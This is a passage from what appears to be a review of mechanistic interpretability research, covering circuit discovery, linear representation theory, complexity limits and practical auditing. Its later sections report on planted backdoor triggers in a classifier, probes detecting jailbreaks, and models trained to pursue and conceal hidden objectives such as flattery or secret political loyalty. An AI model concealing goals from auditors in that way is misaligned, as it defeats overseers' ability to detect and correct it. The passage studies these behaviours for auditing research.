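The researchers then strengthened or weakened each group. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but adjusting the "state" group did not change it. By adjusting only one of the "say a capital" neurons, they could also make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

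This is strong evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, rather than having memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair. The account is much less complete than the one for modular addition. The six groups cover 9 percent of the neurons the method selected, and the researchers chose these groups partly because their descriptions made sense. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

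### A hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues also tested how few neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. The model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do", so it must match the verb to "athlete" and ignore "managers". For each of the four sentence patterns of this kind in their benchmark, they ranked the neurons by their contributions on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

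Two scores measure how well the selected neurons account for the model's preference for the right verb. Faithfulness is how much of that preference remains when the selected neurons work normally and all the others are set to their average values. Completeness is how much remains when only the selected neurons are set to their averages, so a score near zero is best. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and with about 200 both scores were almost perfect.

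Earlier studies had needed far more neurons, mainly because they measured the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find compact circuits in existing models.

But a list of 200 neurons does not explain how they find the subject. Researchers also need the connections between the neurons, which are much more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 or so most important neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80 percent. That is too many for anyone to read as an explanation, so the researchers say they need better automatic descriptions and principled ways to group neurons.

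### Training networks to have fewer connections

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trained models that have far fewer connections from the start, because the vast majority of their weights are zero. In an ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, each neuron is connected to every input, for a total of a million connections. If only one weight in 1,000 may be nonzero, each neuron is connected to one input on average, and a person can trace the connections by hand.

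The team argues that other methods get readable circuits by hiding complicated computations inside units that nobody fully understands, such as dictionary entries. The circuits may then partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. In a sparse model, by contrast, researchers can follow a circuit down to individual weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the field's aim as completely reverse engineering a model's computations, and these circuits are the closest anyone has come to that in a language model. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher can often fully understand one of them in a day.

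Gao acknowledges in the same essay that his team tested the circuits by setting everything else to its average value, which is a weaker test than the strictest ones available. He also says that neurons or connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits. Forcing most weights to zero makes it easier to find readable circuits for simple tasks, but evidently does not make the whole model readable. Gao thinks the method could eventually produce a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, released in 2018. He also suggests linking a sparse model to part of an existing one, which could help explain a model that nobody designed to be legible.

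### Comparing the shares explained

Most of these studies express their success as a percentage, but they are not percentages of the same thing.

| Network | Behaviour covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer for modular addition | All 12,769 inputs | Five frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the scores |
| Digit classifier with one hidden layer | Handwritten digits | A quadratic formula explains over 95% of the variation in the outputs |
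| GPT-2 Small | Choosing between two names in 15 sentence templates | 26 heads keep 87% of the right name's lead |
| Chinchilla 70B | Choosing a letter on six exam topics | 45 heads and MLPs make up 80% of the positive direct contributions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Singular or plural verbs in four sentence patterns | About 200 neurons keep nearly all of the preference for the right verb |

The percentages barely fall as the networks get larger, even though the largest model in the table has hundreds of times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. But the behaviours explained make up a shrinking share of what the networks can do. The first explanation covers everything its network was trained to do, while the circuit for names covers one kind of sentence in a model that can continue any English text, and doesn't explain why the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

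The explanations also differ in kind. For modular addition, the researchers gave a formula for each step and replaced parts of the network with it. For subject-verb agreement, they showed that a small set of neurons is enough, without saying what most of those neurons compute. The highest score in the table therefore belongs to one of the least detailed explanations. A list of parts still tells researchers where to look, but they found the identities behind modular addition by examining what the parts do.

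## What mathematics says about linear structure and the limits of explanation

Experiments can show that networks store features as directions, but they can't show why or prove that a network has no explanation. Theorists have worked on both problems, though most of their proofs rest on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

### Reading and steering at the last layer

The best-known formal version of the linear representation hypothesis comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from the last step of a language model, which compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a vector γ(y) for each possible next word:

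P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

They define a concept as anything that can change while the rest stays the same, such as gender, which changes from male to female between "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction if differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") all point the same way, even if their lengths differ.

If we divide the probabilities of two words and take the logarithm, we get

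log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The right-hand side is a linear function of λ(x), so if the differences are parallel, the same direction works as a gender probe for every pair of words.

Steering is a separate matter, because the steering vector has to change one concept and leave the others alone. Suppose a model has two dimensions and four words:

| Word | γ |
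|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi (French for "king") | (1, 1) |
| reine (French for "queen") | (2, 1) |

The gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the log-odds of female over male and of French over English by 1 each. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. So steering gender without changing language requires a different direction from the one used to read gender. This may partly explain why accurate probes for truth and other concepts often steered badly, although those experiments were not about the last layer.

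Park and colleagues reconcile the two directions by changing how we measure angles. Their causal inner product puts concepts that can vary independently of each other at right angles. Using it amounts to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace each γ with Aγ and each λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ without changing any probability. In the example, we can choose A so that gender becomes (1, 0) and French becomes (0, 1). The steering vector for gender then also becomes (1, 0), so the two directions for gender are the same. Park and colleagues prove that this works in general if such an inner product exists and there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

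They estimate the inner product using the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This relies on the assumption that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it is female. The formula gives the right answer for the four words above. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, they found directions for various concepts, including gender and language. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

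The right angles themselves are weak evidence about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of that model's vectors, two random directions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.016. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the inverse covariance can push random vectors even closer to right angles. This objection does not affect the theorems about reading and steering.

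Many concepts, such as whether a word is about an animal, have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to cover them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead builds each concept from several directions. A bird, for example, is anything that scores above a threshold on each of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". The scores are linear, but applying the thresholds is a nonlinear step.

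### Why training would make the differences parallel

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why a model would have such directions. They assume that text comes from hidden yes-or-no concepts, some of which the context leaves open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender. The next word then reveals the value of every concept.

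Their first argument assumes that the model gives the same odds of male to female in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) and λ(x)·(γ("woman") − γ("man")) equal the same constant in all these contexts, so any discrepancy between the two vector differences must be orthogonal to λ(x) in each of them. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but independence is a strong assumption for real text, where gender correlates with occupations, names and much else.

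The second argument covers contexts that determine the gender, and it relies on the behavior of gradient descent. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be zero, but an exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps lowering the probability. Let v be the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". Training makes λ·v increasingly large for female contexts and increasingly negative for male ones, so v keeps growing while its direction settles on the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, which are the same for every pair of words that differ in gender, so all the differences end up parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two of them approaches 1 as training continues.

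The proof holds the context vectors fixed, but in real training they change too. In simulations that trained both together, linear structure still appeared, even when the researchers generated the relations between concepts at random. Some of the theory's predictions also held in Llama-2. The argument doesn't depend on the transformer design, so linear structure may be a by-product of predicting words through a formula like the one above. The argument takes yes-or-no concepts as given, so it can explain why a model that distinguishes male from female would do so along one direction, but not why the model would use that concept at all.

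Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach a related result without assuming that the text reveals every concept. They show that

λ(x) ≈ A·(log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …) + b

where each cᵢ is one possible combination of all the concepts. The last-layer vector is thus roughly a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of these combinations, given the text. There are a great many of them. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and λ(x) has only a few thousand dimensions, so A has to compress them heavily. The formula alone does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover each concept, and the researchers need further assumptions to get from it to probing and steering.

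One of their assumptions is nearly the opposite of Jiang and colleagues'. For the approximation to hold, there must be a set of reference words that all imply almost the same probabilities for the concepts, whereas in the earlier model every word reveals the concepts completely. Both models end with a language model comparing λ(x) with each γ(y), and both proofs probably depend mainly on that step.

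### When equally good models must share the structure

Two language models may give exactly the same probabilities for every text and still have different numbers inside. Suppose both have d dimensions at the last layer. For any word y and a fixed reference word y₀, equal probabilities require that

λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ′(x)·(γ′(y) − γ′(y₀))

where the primes mark the second model. If the vocabulary contains d words whose differences from y₀ point in d independent directions, there are enough equations to solve for λ(x). The solution is λ(x) = Bλ′(x), with the same matrix B for every text. So the two sets of vectors can differ only by a linear map. Liu and colleagues call this diversity requirement mild, since random starting weights almost always satisfy it.

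Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so if gender has a direction in one of the models, it has one in the other, although the angles between directions may differ. *All or None* (2024) shows that, for each of several linear properties of next-token predictors, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same probabilities have the property or none do. Among such models, linear structure at the last layer therefore doesn't depend on the particular training run. But the result doesn't establish whether all of them or none of them have a given property, and no two real models have exactly the same probabilities.

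It also doesn't apply to earlier layers. A middle layer could store a feature non-linearly and later layers could convert it to a linear form, with no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues point out that the formal results of Park, Jiang and their co-authors have the same limit. Yet experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one study of a 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Most of the non-linear representations in the survey were at the last layer, where theory gives the most reason to expect linear ones. Nobody has explained this. The theorems are therefore weak support for the probes and dictionaries that researchers use on middle layers, and those methods need separate evidence.

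The training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe a finding that linear relations tend to emerge when the two related items often appear together in the training text, like countries and their capitals, and not when they rarely do, like companies and their chief executives. This would fit GPT-J's poor results for chief executives, but the finding is only a correlation so far.

### The linear approximation at initialisation

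The 2023 essay that called networks almost linear had a different explanation to offer. As networks get larger, their weights move less during training, so perhaps a large network stays close to a linear approximation around its random starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The formula is linear in the weights but not in the input x, since ∇f can depend on x in any way. Theorists call the theory of this approximation the neural tangent kernel.

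A rough calculation shows why the weights barely move. Suppose the output is a sum over n neurons, divided by √n to keep it from growing with the width of the network. Training can change the output by 1 if it changes each neuron's output weight by about 1/√n, because n changes of that size, divided by √n, add up to 1. With a million neurons, each weight moves by about 0.001.

But if the weights barely move, the hidden activations barely change either. A neuron that detects French would have to exist in the random network before training began. In *Tensor Programs IV*, Yang and Hu (2021) proved that infinitely wide networks with the usual scaling cannot learn features, and proposed scalings under which they can. The main change is to divide the output by the width n instead of √n. Each weight must then change by about 1 to have the same effect, however wide the network is.

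*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output is scaled down, its neurons' weights grow and gather around the three directions that matter. When the output is scaled up, the error still falls but the weights hardly move. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes the poor performance of infinitely wide networks partly to weak training methods, and closes the gap with a better one. That is a reason not to dismiss such models as predictors, but good predictions from fixed random features would not explain how features form.

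Networks evidently form representations during training. The Othello model represented the board far better than a random network did. The linear approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning, which Simon and colleagues say may happen close to the regime where it holds. But it can't be the main reason a trained model has a direction for French.

### How many features a layer can hold

If features are directions, how many can a layer of d neurons store? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found that the answer depends on how the network reads them back. They separate two claims that people often treat as one:

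- Linear representation: the activations h are a sum of strengths times directions, as in the usual formula for the hypothesis.
- Linear accessibility: each feature i has a fixed vector bᵢ for which the reading bᵢ·h is close to the feature's strength.

Let m be the total number of features and k the largest number active at once. Earlier results show that about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough if features can be read by any method. If every feature must be read linearly, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m neurons are enough and that at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features and 100 active at once, these formulas give about 900 neurons for unrestricted reading and between 20,000 and 140,000 for linear reading. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the growth rates are more reliable than the totals. Doubling the number of active features roughly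 doubles the neurons needed for unrestricted reading and roughly quadruples them for linear reading.

The square comes from interference between features. When k features are active, each adds error to the readings of the others, so keeping the total error below ε requires each pair to overlap by no more than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about (k/ε)². The logarithm appears because some of the many pairs will overlap more than is typical.

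This still allows many features to be stored in superposition. For a fixed k, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons roughly squares it. Giving each reading a constant and a non-linear function doesn't increase the capacity much, even though a ReLU made it possible to store three features in a plane. But Garg and colleagues require accurate readings for every possible combination of k features, including the least favourable. With 100 active features in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the worst case is 99 overlaps of 1/64 that all have the same sign, which gives an error of about 1.5. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the error is about 0.16. A network that tolerates rare bad readings could therefore hold many more features than the theorem allows.

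The proof also shows that the directions that store features such as "cat" and "happy" need not be at right angles to each other, as long as the vector that reads each feature is nearly at right angles to the direction that stores the other. As in the example with kings and queens, the vector that reads a feature is separate from the vector that writes it.

### When a dictionary of features is unique

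Sparse autoencoders learn different dictionaries from different starting numbers, and the same three researchers asked when there is a single right one to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions out of a list of M, that the directions are distinct enough to recover the strengths, and that the inputs use the possible combinations of features richly. They then prove that:

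- no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with K or fewer entries per input, unless it has more than M entries in all and still needs K per input;
- any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K entries for some input.

They explain the second point with an analogy. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one.

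The theorem assumes that such a list of features exists. Peng and colleagues note that, because real dictionaries vary so much, a reader could take the theorem's strong conclusion as evidence against this assumption. They respond with a second theorem, about dictionaries that are too small. Under further conditions, including the right level of sparsity, a small dictionary recovers the most common features first, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. Two imperfect dictionaries could then differ substantially and still share a core of real features.

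They tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while a standard statistical method usually produced no shared features and never more than 15 percent. In some cases, a broad feature that had split up in a medium-sized dictionary reappeared in a larger one, as the theory predicts.

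These results are better than the earlier work on instability would suggest, and they count in the theory's favour because they could have gone against it. But a feature's persistence across dictionaries does not prove that the network uses it. Random transformers also yielded sensible-looking entries, and those might persist too.

### Which representations count as the same

In the example with kings and queens, the angle between gender and French was 45 degrees in one set of coordinates and 90 in another, although the model's output was identical. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that we can't say whether a property like this angle is a fact about the model until we decide which transformations change only the description. If every invertible linear map does, then whether two directions are parallel is a fact about the representation,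 but angles and lengths are not. If only rotations and uniform rescalings do, angles are facts too. Lengths are also facts only if rescalings are excluded.

A network's design sometimes determines whether the angles between its internal vectors can be trusted. An attention head compares queries with keys, so stretching all the keys in one direction and shrinking the queries to match changes no output. In Chinchilla, the keys for A, B, C and D sat near the corners of a tetrahedron, but this rescaling could make the tetrahedron lopsided without changing any of the model's answers. The rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

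Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. A steering vector, a probe and a plane that holds the days of the week are different kinds of object, and they change differently when the coordinates change. In one well-known study of refusal in chatbots, the researchers added a vector to the activations and also removed the activations' component along its direction. The vector's length affects only the first operation. Both experiments worked, and the researchers reported a single refusal direction. Neither step was a mistake, but the two results support each other less directly than they seem to.

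Lee and colleagues want anyone making a claim to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to specify whether the claim is about reading the feature or about the model's use of it. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis can dismiss any counterexample as a feature they didn't have in mind. The demand is reasonable for a phrase that, by their count, appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025. With claims this specific, nobody will prove or refute the hypothesis for neural networks in general.

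### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

The strongest mathematical case for inscrutability comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the search for circuits. In one of the simplest, we are given a network of MLP layers, a single input and a number u, and must find at most u neurons that still produce the network's output for that input when all the others are removed.

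This problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. Trying every set of neurons is impractical, since even a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ sets. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many versions remain hard even if we accept an approximate answer, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest or a method that is right most of the time. Finding a circuit that must match the network on all inputs can be even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit may take too long.

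Some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and, in most cases, the empty one doesn't, so at some step removing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. With 1,000 neurons, we can find such a step in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, in which the next neuron to be removed is essential. The circuit may contain many neurons that aren't needed, but it can still be useful for controlling the network.

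The theorems are about how hard it is to find a small circuit. They don't rule out that small circuits exist or that people could understand one once they had it. They also set a standard that researchers rarely try to meet. For example, the people who found the circuit for names in GPT-2 did not claim that it was the smallest possible.

### Several explanations of one network

An explanation of how a network works may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

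Researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one bit is on and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first bit is on or only the second is. The two have different intermediate steps. To test whether a network follows one of them, researchers match each intermediate step to some of the neurons, replace those neurons' values with values from a run on another input, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

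This doesn't contradict the result that equally good models share their linear structure. That result is about the vectors at the last layer, while Méloux and colleagues ask how a network arrives at them. Their finding is a count for some very small networks, not a general theorem. XOR has only four cases, so there are few observations to tell the recipes apart. More evidence may rule some out. In the two-neuron XOR network from the textbook, for example, the hidden activations are identical for (0,1) and (1,0), so the network can't be using the recipe that needs to know which bit is on.

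Still, the usual tests are evidently too weak to single out one explanation, and larger networks have many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and require only that an explanation let them predict or control the network, or they could require it to pass several kinds of test. The account of modular addition came close to meeting the second standard, since it was based on the network's weights, its activations and the effects of removing parts.

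### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Other researchers also allow matches to directions that run across many neurons, which are still linear. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the match can be any function, then under fairly mild conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that its activations can, in principle, lead to every possible output.

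Such a match is possible if every input produces a distinct activation. A complicated enough function can then identify the input from the activation and return the value that the algorithm's intermediate step should have for that input. When the test requires a different value, the function supplies an activation from which the later layers produce the required output. The function itself carries out the algorithm, so the network need not implement any of it. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The match passed every test, although the models couldn't do the task.

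Probing has the same problem on a smaller scale. The non-linear probes in the first Othello study were probably computing the colour of each disc themselves. A linear map can do far less of this computation, since it can't even compute XOR. If an algorithm matches a network through a linear map, the network must have done most of the computation.

In interpretability, linearity is both a finding and an assumption. Researchers looked for directions and often found ones that the network uses. But explanations also need some limit on how we read the activations, such as linearity, because without one we learn nothing from a successful match. Linearity may be the wrong limit. For example, a linear map would miss the tokens that small recurrent networks store at different sizes along the same direction. A slightly more flexible map might catch them, but no theorem establishes how much flexibility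 is too much. Comparing the result with a random network is a sensible safeguard, even for linear methods, since a search along single directions found an apparently effective one in an MLP layer of GPT-2 with random weights.

### From the worst case to trained networks

Cryptography can also be used to build networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient test reveals. Like the hardness theorems, this shows that there are networks on which no practical method works, but it leaves open whether the networks people actually train are among them.

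Adolfi and colleagues defend starting from the worst case because nobody knows enough about trained networks to say what makes them special. They add that existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or disagree with one another, which is what we would expect if the problem were hard in practice. But those failures could have other causes, such as poor tests or the wrong choice of parts.

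Finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard in general, even for a network of three neurons, yet developers train networks with billions of weights every day. Gradient descent works because the networks and data people use are nothing like the worst case. The search for circuits may also be hard in general but manageable in practice. Researchers are also starting to look for guarantees about particular networks instead of all possible ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

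The hardness theorems are about how much computation a search requires, and the other two results are about having too many explanations to choose from. None of these results proves that a trained language model lacks an explanation, and none supports Bowman's separate argument from size. They do give good reason to doubt that any method will work on every network, which matters most if someone has designed a network to deceive.

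Simon and colleagues think that theorists should spend less effort on the worst case. Their fourteen-author paper argues that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, though they call present understanding primitive and say that theory plays little role in everyday practice. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight at every step, which is better access than most sciences have to what they study.

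One of their examples is a network with its non-linear functions removed. Its output is linear in the input, but its training is non-linear because the layers' weights multiply one another. For two layers and simple starting conditions, theorists can solve the equations of training exactly. The task splits into independent patterns, and the amount of each one the network has learned, a, grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a), where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

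Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts averages and overall quantities, and they explicitly say it should not try to describe everything. They compare this theory to the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability to their biology. The gas laws predict the pressure in a tank without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, such a theory might predict how fast a network will learn, or that its features will lie along directions, but researchers would still have to find out what a particular network has learned.

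## Whether the explanations help to predict and audit models

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do and find flaws that nobody has pointed out. Researchers have built practical tests of both. The easiest task in these tests is to detect a known property, such as whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. It is harder to discover a problem without knowing what to look for, and harder still to rule a problem out.

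### Flaws planted in an image classifier

Tools for finding a network's flaws are hard to score when nobody knows which flaws it has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting 12 flaws in an image classifier. They retrained it on data in which a tiny share of the pictures contained a trigger and had a wrong label. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time. Redrawing a picture in the style of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream". If a picture happened to contain a fork, the network answered "cicada" 31 percent of the time.

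The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Even when given pictures that contained a trigger, most struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector did.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate images meant to provoke a particular wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images for each flaw and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. People picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any tool, and no tool worked for flaws that depend on a picture's style. Images based on neurons inside the network helped less than images based on the output neuron for the wrong answer. They take this as a sign that studying a few inner neurons may reveal little about a network's overall behaviour.

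This was also easier than real debugging, because the tools were given the wrong answer to aim for and the participants had the right trigger among their options. The researchers add that planted flaws tend to be unusually strong, so natural ones may be harder to find. They also caution that a tool could fail on 12 flaws and a multiple-choice survey and still be valuable. In 2023, the best tools could sometimes help a person recognise a flaw on a short list, which is much easier than finding one unaided.

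### Harmful requests and 113 other tasks

By 2025, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do better. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request and only asked how many words it contained. The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

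The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few dictionary entries to do better, because each entry was supposed to stand for a single concept, whereas a linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. No single entry could fit even the training data. A detector that combined about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's copies of the activations lost 0.04 to 0.05 in AUROC on those prompts, so the copies evidently left out some information about harmful intent.

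Although the probe outperformed the autoencoder, the autoencoder helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of its entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

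Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much wider comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They deliberately created hard conditions. In some experiments, the detectors had as few as two training examples or very few examples of one category. In others, the researchers mislabeled up to half of the training examples, or changed the language or wording of the test prompts. The autoencoders did not help on average in any of these conditions, and they beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2 percent of the tasks.

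Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a result can arise when ordinary probes lack a good way to use every token of a prompt. The autoencoder-based probes' share of wins rose to 19.6 percent when they could use every token instead of only the last, then fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers gave ordinary probes a good way to do the same.

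One failure could be traced to a single dictionary entry labeled "mentions of living rooms". The entry identified English prompts containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts. It doesn't respond to the French phrase at all, which nobody could have guessed from the label.

### Why the simplest tool won

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both assume that features are directions, so the probe's better performance is not evidence against linear structure. Its score of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks is good evidence that the model represents something close to harmful intent along a direction. But the probe's success is only weak evidence that researchers understand the model, because a probe finds only what it was trained to find.

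Marks, who had earlier studied truth probes with Tegmark, goes further and argues that a probe shouldn't count as interpretability at all if it only serves as a classifier and nobody examines its direction. When such a probe performs best, he concludes that people need interpretability less often than they thought. He also doubts that the DeepMind experiment tests how good a dictionary is, because even a perfect one might not produce detectors that work better on new data.

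A reader in the same discussion suggests this is because "harmful intent" is a human concept and the model may use a slightly different one. A probe trained on human labels is trained to detect the human concept, but a dictionary is supposed to contain the model's own, so it would be fairer to test whether the dictionary helps to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

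A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that the probing result was only one reason for losing confidence in autoencoders. Several other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, and uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* accepts that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use autoencoders to discover unknown features. The interpretability company Goodfire objects, in *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, that most such comparisons use clean labels and familiar data, which could underrate autoencoders in real use. This criticism is fair for some tests, but Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels and changed the data, and the autoencoders still did worse.

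Marks expects interpretability to matter most where nobody can collect the labels. For example, one model might report what it believes, and another what it thinks the user believes. The two give the same answers whenever the user is right, and if the user can't recognize their own mistakes, it is hard to find examples that separate the models. Another participant doubts that this will come up often, because people could put the effort into creating the missing examples instead of into interpretability.

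### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. It trained a model to pursue one and conceal it when questioned, then asked four teams of researchers to identify it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

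This was a real discovery, since the teams did not know the objective beforehand. However, the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Marks, who led the study, later said that simply searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to using autoencoders in this game.

Anthropic then had AI agents play the game, because agents, unlike people, can start over without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

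Interpretability played a smaller role in a broader test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them all not to admit it. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses. With conversation alone, one of its guesses was right about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent. They used another model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses, which requires no access to the network's activations.

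The interpretability tools had mixed results. In one group of models, a tool that answers questions about activations raised the auditor's success rate at detecting hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent. Sparse autoencoders generally helped less, though they pointed to the same behaviour in some models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without improving the auditor's success rate, because the auditor used the tool too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

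### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder is meant to make such evidence easier to read. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. One copy stays fixed and supplies an activation h. The second, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and turns it into an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts the second and third copies to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report

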